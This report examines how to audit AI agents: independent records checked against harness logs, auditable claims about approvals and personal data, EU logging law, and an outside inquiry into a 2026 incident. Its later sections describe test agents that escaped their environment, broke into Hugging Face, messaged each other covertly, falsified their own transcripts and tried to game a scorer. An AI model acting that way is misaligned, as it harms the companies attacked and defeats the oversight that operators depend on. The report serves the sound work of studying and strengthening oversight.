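- A piece that is in the harness's log but not in the independent record is an addition or a rewrite, such as the invented sentence about passing tests.

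Some differences are harmless, because a harness also writes its own notes, such as a message that it has stopped. The program needs a short list of exemptions for these notes, and the number of false alarms depends largely on how good that list is.

The comparison found every falsehood in the 28 deliberately false records that the hash chain had accepted. The most informative test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed all rules and exemptions before any of the records existed. In that test, the comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added text flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for missing text correctly flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, because the harness had dropped calls.

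The results were worse in an earlier set of runs. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but the check for added text also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output often never goes back to the model, so the proxy has nothing to match it with. After the researchers read the records and extended the exemptions, only one clean record was still flagged.

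The clean result on the 84 runs therefore came after the researchers had learned how these harnesses behave. The rules were still strict enough to catch a mismatch, since all 199 clean records from the two sets raised an alarm when the researchers compared them with the independent record of a different task. But a firm that applied the method to an unfamiliar harness should probably expect something closer to the 37 alarms at first. Someone would have to examine those alarms and decide which differences are harmless, and could exempt a real problem by mistake.

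The checks also stood up fairly well to deliberate attempts at evasion, although the researchers had to close one gap.

The comparison has to be mechanical. When Dai and colleagues simply gave the models the independent record along with the harness's log, the models named the fault no more often than before. They cited more outside evidence, but much of it was the agent's own statements. The proxy can prove that the model wrote "I sent nothing outside the firm", which is useful if the firm later denies the message exists, but that proof doesn't show that the statement is true.

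A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. One harness built for the study changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the proxy stored the same false result as the log. The monitoring software had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which shows whether it failed. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs with a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. For the law firm, the equivalent would be a harness that reports to the model that the summary went to the barrister when it went somewhere else. The record of messages between the harness and the model would match the log, and only the mail gateway would show the real recipient.

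### What the second record costs and misses

The independent record has to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the log it checks. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. The proxy delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond. The basic mechanism needs about 230 lines of code, and each log format needs 15 to 26 more. A small firm could probably afford this, but it might not have anyone to maintain it.

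A more serious problem is that the operator usually runs the proxy too, and could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues found a copy the operator couldn't rewrite at the provider, which stores the calls it receives. For the 84 runs, they retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the proxy's record exactly. When they later tested two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Those copies matched too, but they had no outside evidence for the remaining calls.

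The researchers checked only one provider. A customer with zero data retention would have no such copies, so a law firm that negotiates this arrangement to protect its clients also gives up evidence that could later support its account.

The method also has gaps. One of the two alterations it missed in the 84 runs changed "failed" to "passed" in the last test output, which never went back to the model. This matters because the last result is often the one people care about. The monitoring software could have shown how the test program ended, but not what it printed. The comparison also ignores the instructions that the harness sends to the model, because no other party observes how the harness composes them.

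All the runs were short programming tasks on machines that the researchers controlled, but an agent that handles client data might use a dozen outside services. A record of programs and files on the firm's own machine wouldn't show what a remote service did with a request, so the firm would need a record from each service or from a gateway in front of it. The general approach should still work with outside services, but nobody has measured how many false alarms it would produce.

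### An intact record of part of a file

Even a record that an outsider wrote and nobody changed can mislead if the observation behind it was incomplete. Suppose the law firm's file reader stops after 30 pages, and a client's folder contains a 52-page document with bank details on page 40. The harness hashes the 30 pages it received and adds the hash to the chain. The operator then signs the chain and sends the latest hash to a witness. Every check will succeed, but an auditor who concludes that the agent examined the whole document and found no bank details will be wrong.

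Ghanem and Al-Bander take their evidence from the company whose fixed checks cut some web pages short. The hashes of those shortened pages would have been correct, and signing or witnessing them would not have shown what was missing. The company, reporting on its own system, also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between two visits. In 294 of them the number of bytes had stayed the same, so a log that recorded only file size would have shown no change.

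An independent record doesn't necessarily help. If the file reader cuts the document before the harness receives it, the log and the proxy's record will contain the same 30 pages. Comparing them can reveal a cut only if it happens between the two records. Dai and colleagues found such cuts with a harness called cline. In some runs, it shortened long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model, while its log kept the full text, so anyone who read only the log would have believed that the model had seen everything. In other runs, the log held a shorter version of a file than the model had received.

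Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record include a statement of its scope, covering whether the observation finished, what set it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. They keep this statement separate from their grades for evidence, because how complete a record is doesn't determine how hard it is to falsify. Without the statement, an auditor can draw conclusions only about what the software observed.

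For the 52-page document, the entry would record that the agent received pages 1 to 30 of 52 because the reader had reached its limit. The harness needs the total page count to write this, and a reader that silently returns the first 30 pages may not supply it. The firm can check whether its reader cuts documents short by using a long test document with a distinctive sentence on the last page. If that sentence is missing from what the model received, the firm's logs of long documents cover only the beginning.

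## Which records would settle a particular claim?

A law firm might keep a signed log of its agent's actions, send the hashes to a witness and route all its mail through a gateway that another team runs. A client who reads that "a person approves every external email" still couldn't check that claim against those records. The claim doesn't specify which emails it covers or what counts as approval, and the client doesn't know where the firm records approvals. Zhao proposes that whoever makes such a claim should provide these details before anyone examines the logs.

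In Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable if it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which determines what verdict follows from the records

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against records. Before accountants accept an engagement, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Settling both points first also prevents an operator from defining a term such as "approval" to fit its records.

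The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### One claim and three logs

Zhao uses invented records to work through the claim about external emails. In the example, a firm's agent may read one client folder, summarise it and email documents. The third version of the firm's policy, P-7, requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a signed permission from an authorisation server, a separate system that issues and logs permissions. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

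The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the original sentence and leaves out emails without attachments, so a client worried about details in the body of a message would learn nothing from a favourable verdict. It also lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient.

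| Record | Who writes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | What the agent sent, and which grant it relied on |
| Grant log | The authorisation server | Who approved which recipient and attachment, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | Recipient, attachment hash and time of each delivery |

An auditor who has only the agent's configuration can see that the agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and that somebody has set up an approval step. She can report the excessive permission, but she cannot yet settle the March claim, because a configuration contains no record of emails.

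All three logs are available for an email sent on 4 March, and they agree. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a signed-in user had approved the grant listed in the agent's log entry. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 to the same recipient, with an attachment whose hash matched. This email met the policy, but verifying the whole claim requires the same match for every other delivery in March.

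On 6 March, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation click from its chat window but no reference to a grant, and the authorisation server has no grant that covers the email. The click isn't an authorisation under P-7, because the agent's own interface recorded it and the entry shows only that something happened under the user's account. A grant from a separate system would tie the user's approval to this attachment and this recipient. A draft internet standard that Zhao uses for the case likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

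If the firm's policy had accepted a click, the email to the press address would not contradict the claim. But an auditor still couldn't support the claim as long as only the agent's software recorded the clicks.

Under P-7 as written, this one email contradicts the March claim if the grant log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved the email. That period may start well before 6 March because P-7 allows approval in advance. The auditor doesn't need to look further back than when the attachment reached its final form, because nobody could have approved its hash before then. Even so, the user may well have wanted to send the email but not gone through the required system.

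For another email, the agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor can't find a grant in any surviving record, but there may have been one, so the verdict on this email is undecidable rather than a violation. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

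An operator with something to hide could exploit this, because "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A client could address this in advance by making retention of the grant log a separate policy, so that losing an hour of the log would contradict a second claim.

Finally, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. The log's signature and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that doesn't write to the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a colleague may have sent the email from the same account. The claim covers only what the agent sent, so a colleague's email would fall outside it. The authorisation server has no grant matching the fourth email, but an auditor again can't decide whether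 the email violates the claim until another record identifies the sender, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it.

Shared accounts are common. According to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity. The others run them on shared keys or a person's credentials. In such an organisation, an auditor with a complete gateway log might still be unable to tell which emails the claim covers.

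### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that some of these gaps don't depend on the auditor's skill. Suppose the agent's log for March lists two emails, each with a valid grant. The log would be the same whether the agent sent only those two emails or also sent a third without a grant and left it out.

An auditor who has only the agent's log reads the same text in both versions, so any fixed rule must give her the same verdict in both, however experienced she is. "Supported" would be wrong in the version with the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other. A rule that never gives a false verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

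If the agent could have broken the policy without changing any record outside the audited party's control, no sound rule can support the claim. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't change this, since they protect only the entries that the audited party submits. A gateway log helps because it records the third email. If the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that email, the auditor can change the verdict from "undecidable" to "contradicted".

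Approvals can have the same problem. Suppose the authorisation server records that a lawyer approved an email to the barrister but doesn't record the attachment. The log would be the same whether she approved the two-page summary that the agent sent or approved a different document and the agent attached the summary anyway. It therefore can't support a claim that a person approved each attachment. An auditor who plans to test that claim has to check in advance which fields the server stores, because the firm can't add a missing field afterwards.

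Supporting a claim about every email requires evidence about all of them, and a single exception refutes it. If the gateway lists 400 emails for March and the auditor matches 399 with valid grants, the claim remains undecidable until she resolves the last one. Many operators would find this harsh, and financial auditors rarely examine every transaction. Zhao's method does not cover sampling, but it could accommodate a claim that allows some exceptions. If the auditor picks 60 of the gateway's emails at random and finds a valid grant for each, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the emails lacked one. This would support the claim "at least 95% of external emails had approval", which is weaker than what most firms would like to publish.

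### Where the assumptions could fail

Zhao assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it didn't take. Real agents don't always satisfy this assumption. Models sometimes report the results of steps that never ran, and Dai and colleagues easily modified a harness so that its log contained an invented statement. If the assumption fails, the "contradicted" verdict becomes less certain. In the 6 March case, the gateway's record proved that somebody sent the attachment, but the auditor relied on the agent's own entry to establish that the agent was the sender. A firm has little reason to invent a violation, though a faulty harness could record a false one by accident. The proofs that a claim can't be supported still hold, because an audited party that can also invent entries has more ways to make a false history look like a true one.

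A more doubtful assumption is that the gateway and the authorisation server are outside the audited party's control. In the case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway's log and its identity team exports the grant log. A partner of the firm who wants to check the team that runs the agent can treat both logs as independent. For a client, the audited party is the whole firm, which could have removed an unapproved email from all three logs. By Zhao's own argument, the client can't conclude from these records that the claim is "supported". She would need a record from outside the firm, perhaps from a separate company that delivers its mail.

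The independent records must also be accurate and complete. Microsoft, rather than the customers being audited, wrote the audit log for Copilot, but the log was still missing file accesses. A mail gateway records only mail, so it wouldn't show the agent uploading the client's folder to a file-sharing site. The March claim would still be true in that case, because an upload isn't an email. A client should therefore check what the operator has left out of the claim as well as the verdict.

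Zhao also assumes that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. But somebody else could use an unlocked laptop. An agent that controls its user's browser might also be able to approve its own request, and the server would record this as the lawyer's approval. The firm could rule that out by requiring a second device for approvals.

Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the lawyer read the document. Zhao suggests letting people approve actions in batches, because approving each action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. A batch is easier to check against the records, but a lawyer who approves fifty documents at once may not read them any more carefully than one who approves them one by one.

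Nobody has yet tested the method on real agents. Zhao describes how researchers could do so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. The proofs show what auditors can't conclude from incomplete records, but not whether two auditors using the same worksheet would agree.

### Claims about versions and test results

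To check a firm's claim that it runs the agent it documented, Zhao would compare the identifiers in the record of a run with the documented versions. The comparison has to include the model, its tool definitions, and controls such as the approval step, because a change to any of these can change what happens to client data. Current guidance may not help much, since a draft by NIST, the American standards agency, covers how to document models and datasets but not yet whole systems.

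The record missing from a claim about test results is often a comparison. Zhao and others built a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations to test tools that detect excessive permissions, such as access to folders an agent doesn't need. Scores range from 0 to 1 and fall with both misses and false alarms. A set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The configurations came from six sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. If an operator advertised only the 0.654, the number would be correct but would be weak evidence that the rules detect excessive permissions well.

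### "The agent disclosed no personal data"

A client would often rather know what the agent disclosed than who approved it. To check the claim "the agent disclosed no personal data", an auditor has to answer several questions, and can answer only some of them from records.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which emails left the firm, and who received them? | Gateway's delivery log |
| Which file did each email carry? | Gateway's hash, compared with the stored file |
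| Does the file contain a name or number from the client list? | Search of the file |
| Could the recipient identify the client from the other details? | Judgement of someone who knows what the recipient could find out |
| Does the law treat those details as personal data? | Legal judgement, under the definition in force |

An auditor first needs to check what the claim covers. A claim limited to email leaves out web searches, uploads and the prompts that the harness sends to the provider. It also leaves out secrets that an agent reveals by which page it opens, without writing anything. Each of these routes needs its own independent record unless the claim explicitly excludes it.

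The auditor also needs the files, because a hash can't show what a document contains. The firm can keep the files while the gateway stores only their hashes, which let the auditor check that each file she reads is the one that was sent. This arrangement fits Zhao's recommendation that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs. If the firm has deleted a file, the auditor can't settle the claim for the email it was attached to.

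The auditor can use the files to support a limited claim, for example that no attachment in March contained a name, address or telephone number from the firm's client list. A program can check this, but it would not flag the summary about the village headteacher. Zhao gives "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a rule that records can't settle, because applying it depends on what the text means.

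The legal definition of personal data makes the judgement harder. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner*, under the draft the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the person. Suppose the law firm replaces names with case numbers and keeps the key. An outside expert who has no way to identify anyone might receive anonymous data. A provider that processes the same text on the firm's instructions would receive personal data, because the draft treats it as having the firm's ability to identify people. An auditor who looks only at the text, and not at who received it, may therefore misjudge whether it is personal data.

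The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026 and may change. The Council of the EU has also agreed its position on a proposal to simplify data protection law, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A claim about personal data should therefore specify the version of the rules, as the email claim did with version 3 of P-7.

The claim can still be checked. The records can prove that the headteacher's summary went to the expert, and most readers would agree that it identifies her. That one email is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting the claim would require a judgement about every message, including many that careful readers might disagree about. The firm could have two lawyers assess the messages separately, using a written definition, and publish how often they disagreed. It should present the result as an expert opinion based on verified documents.

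### What the law requires systems to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by a German engineering association, the logs should help to identify risks and major changes, let the supplier monitor the system after release, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The Act sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in public places. Logs from these systems must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

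Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. A provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires something else. This minimum is short for checking claims about past conduct. An auditor who asked in October about emails sent in March might find that the firm had lawfully deleted the relevant logs.

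As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A law firm's agent that summarises folders and sends emails would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranked the firm's job applicants probably would.

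The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which builds on it, are meant to fill in the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as the link to the Act. Once the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

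Zhao notes that in September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was under approval. Arthur Cox reported on 2 December that the first standard the Commission cited for the Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management, not logging. The European logging standard might still contain known problems when it appears, because a temporary measure lets the European standards bodies skip the formal vote on an AI standard after a favourable consultation and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

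The drafts leave important choices to the company that builds the system. According to VDE's summary of the international draft, the information to log includes errors, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers, but the draft doesn't impose a fixed format. The May 2026 draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazards or detecting major modifications, and sets requirements for how to determine exactly which events a system logs. Two companies could follow the same procedure and keep different logs. For example, a company that didn't consider an email to a stranger hazardous might not log its recipient.

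The draft internet standard from Zhao's case comes closer to what an auditor of agents needs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposed in February to apply existing login and permission standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. In April, Otsuka and colleagues rated the proposal only a partial solution, partly because its security sections were unfinished. By September it had become a working-group draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

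That draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Zhao points out that the fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum and show that the agent sent an email at 15:40, but not to whom. The draft also lets each organisation choose its own policy and criteria for compliance, so an auditor who had only the draft and the log would not know what to test.

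A general duty to log can't easily solve this, because different claims require different records. Article 12 concerns events that the AI system itself records. In the email case, the decisive evidence came from an authorisation server and a mail gateway, which are usually separate from the AI system. A firm could comply fully with Article 12, keep the agent's log for six months, and still have no record of whether a person approved each attachment.

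Zhao would like future guidance to require a second writer, such as a gateway, for every type of action with serious consequences, and to tie each approval to the exact details it covers. Clients can already ask an operator, before signing a contract, to state its claims in the auditable form, name who writes each record, and agree to let an auditor of the client's choice obtain those records.

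## What can an outside auditor establish, and with what access?

The claims an auditor can refute depend on what access the operator gives her. The operator could let her use the agent as a customer would, send her log entries, or have her work on site with an account on its systems.

| Access | A claim she could refute | A claim out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Using the product | "The agent never emails a client's documents to strangers" | "No client's documents went to a stranger last March" |
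| Watching its traffic | "The agent sends no identity numbers to outside tools" | "The provider deletes every prompt after 30 days" |
| Reading logs the company supplies | "The agent opened only the folder it needed" | "These are all the tasks in which it opened a folder" |
| Drawing records from the company's systems herself | "We gave you the log of every task" | "Nobody copied files to a machine that keeps no log" |
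| Working inside the company | "Our staff follow up every alert" | "No employee is hiding anything from you" |

Simpler methods remain useful even when an auditor has more access. Korman found the gap in Copilot's audit log just by using the product, and an auditor inside Microsoft could have read every entry without noticing the gap.

### Testing the product and its traffic

An auditor who can only use the product can still test for leaks by planting fake data. She might give the agent a folder about an invented client, with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a stranger later writes to that address, the agent or one of the services behind it has passed it on. A single message refutes a claim that the data stays inside the firm, although it doesn't show which component leaked it.

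Finding no leaks is much weaker evidence than finding one. An agent that leaks something in 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tests without a leak (0.99¹⁰⁰), and about a 5% chance of completing 300. Many leaks would also go unnoticed because the recipient never writes back.

Watching the agent's traffic avoids the second problem, since the auditor sees what leaves without waiting for a reaction. An observer on the office network would usually see only which servers the agent contacted, because the contents are encrypted. A tool that runs alongside the agent can read the data before it leaves. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes such a tool for ordinary users, which compares what an agent does with what its privacy policy permits.

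A privacy policy is written for people, so AudAgent first turns it into rules that a program can check. Several language models read the policy and extract, for each type of data, what the agent collects, under which conditions, for what purpose, to whom it may disclose the data, and how long it may keep it. The models then vote on the result. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows the company to collect location data when people use its services, in order to give more accurate responses, and to disclose that data to hosting providers and customer-support vendors.

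While the agent works, a local program scans the data going in and out for sensitive items such as email addresses. Suppose a user asks the agent to look up a friend and save his profile, and the agent passes the friend's email address to a web search tool. The policy may never mention email addresses, so AudAgent uses a category map that classifies them as contact information. It then checks whether the policy allows the agent to disclose contact information to that kind of recipient, and shows the user any violation as it happens.

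Zheng and colleagues tested AudAgent on agents built with common frameworks, including Microsoft's AutoGen. Many agents, including ones running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process social security numbers through third-party tools, and many privacy policies had no explicit safeguards for such numbers. An agent could therefore follow its policy and still pass on a number whose misuse is illegal, so AudAgent blocks these operations regardless of the policy.

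The tool depends on two steps that can fail without anyone noticing. Models that vote on what a policy means may misread it in the same way, and a scanner that looks for recognisable items would probably not flag the summary about the village headteacher.

AudAgent also requires the software that controls the agent to run on the user's device. If the whole agent runs on a provider's servers, only the request and the answer pass through the user's device. Even with a local agent, the tool can't track data after it leaves the device. Zheng and colleagues assume that providers and tool services follow the agreed protocol and receive only what the agent sends them. A client who doubts this, for example because she suspects that the provider keeps prompts too long, can't check it from the traffic.

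### What "deep access" would add

Checking claims about what happens on a company's own machines requires examining information that the company doesn't publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should routinely examine such information at the companies building the most capable models. They include theft of user data among the risks that auditors should cover.

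According to their review, most outside assessments of AI today use only public information and products. Readers often can't tell what the test conditions were, whether the results apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

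Brundage and colleagues also object to assessments that test one model or component and draw conclusions about a whole company. A law firm's AI agent could pass every test while the provider's staff copied its prompts to an unprotected server. They want auditors to interview employees and to see governance records, training processes and the inner workings of models where the audit requires it.

To tell readers how much an audit can support, they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

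- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

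Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A favourable report at either level does not rule out that the company deceived its auditors. The report can still be useful, because many false claims come from ignorance or a misread rule, and an outside auditor can find those by comparing statements with records.

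Audits also go out of date. Providers change models and software often, so a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the law firm's auditor approved the agent on the condition that all mail passes through the gateway, her approval would end when somebody connected a file-sharing tool.

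Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would benefit if it persuaded people. But their account of the evidence gap is easy to test against a real case, because in summer 2026 a company let outsiders investigate a serious incident.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. At first, neither company could explain the incident from its own records.

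Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an attack by autonomous agents and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not know which model had powered the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which nobody had yet connected with Hugging Face. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account in its own investigation. Both companies' records were needed to identify the attacker, because Hugging Face's did not show who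 had broken in, and OpenAI's showed agents misbehaving but not whom they had attacked.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the company did not say what data the agent had accessed or how long its access had lasted. According to the technical report of 26 August, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and placed some private data in public datasets on Hugging Face's site.

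The report also contained facts that OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using a software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator rights over the store. They took the store offline, and similar tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders of its incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication.

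### What the outside inquiry added

OpenAI had meanwhile invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen beforehand.

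METR and Redwood mainly added an explanation of the agents' motive. In OpenAI's account, agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to find solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would look valid, but they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check.

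The inquiry also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many looked for ways to falsify their records because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 20% of the agents in the data expressed a clear interest in falsifying them.

OpenAI says in its report that the activity had no impact on customer data, which is probably the most important claim for customers. METR and Redwood did not check it. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and that scope excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, the events in May that OpenAI had already described, and everything after 13 July. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company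 CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the public has the claim about customer data only from OpenAI. The same is true of the missed alerts, though an admission of that kind needs less outside support.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. The report contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. The outside inquiry partly made up for the missing prompt. It found that the instructions told agents to use only one intended route to a solution and warned that any other would fail.

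### Which logs survived

| Record | What investigators had | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs on an outside machine, matched with Hugging Face's platform logs | About 17,600 actions, 9 to 13 July | Only the actions that investigators could recover |
| Agents' message board, held by OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also used other channels, and had administrator rights before OpenAI copied the board |
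| Transcripts of agents' work, held by OpenAI | About 1,300, with the agents' written reasoning | Missing passages, some early cut-offs, falsified entries |

According to a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered the attacking agent's own logs from a machine it had used, then correlated the actions in them with Hugging Face's logs. Because the agent had not written Hugging Face's logs, they gave independent support for its record, but any action that left no trace in either set would still be missing.

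OpenAI's transcripts were incomplete. When the software reset an agent's working environment, it could wipe the recent part of the record, and some transcripts seemed to end early. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sequence. They checked their reconstruction against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

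In at least 96 transcripts, the researchers also found that agents had falsified entries, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. Dai and colleagues had modified harnesses to produce false records, but here agents in a real incident had interfered with the software that records their commands. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. In one, the output of a command was just the word "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found no extensive or subtle falsification, but they acknowledge that sufficiently skilful falsification might not be detectable from the transcript.

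To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives only rough estimates, and this check can't account for any of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched that never used the board.

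The researchers could run the test only because they had asked for more transcripts. OpenAI at first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what this selection might miss, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen simply because the agent had interacted with the board. The larger set overlapped with the first and led to substantial revisions. Until their third visit, the researchers had thought a recurring term on the board referred to a phase of some project, but it was usually the name of the agent handing out much of the work.

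They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction. An auditor with direct access could have run the search herself and compared the number of results, a modest but useful check on the company's attestation.

A further weakness was that the researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word). These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, they failed to make clear that an agent had used a harmless-sounding description for a malicious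 change to Hugging Face's code. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific instance.

Investigators from outside the company can therefore still rely on a component that was involved in the conduct they are examining. Giving part of the analysis to another developer's model would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

### How much access an inquiry needs

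A month before the report, METR published its view of what investigators need after such an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said they should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

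OpenAI provided some of what is on this list. The researchers spoke with nine employees in some depth and read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, including for its own researchers. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the researchers had included over 100 in their private report. METR adds that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It says this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting,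 but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

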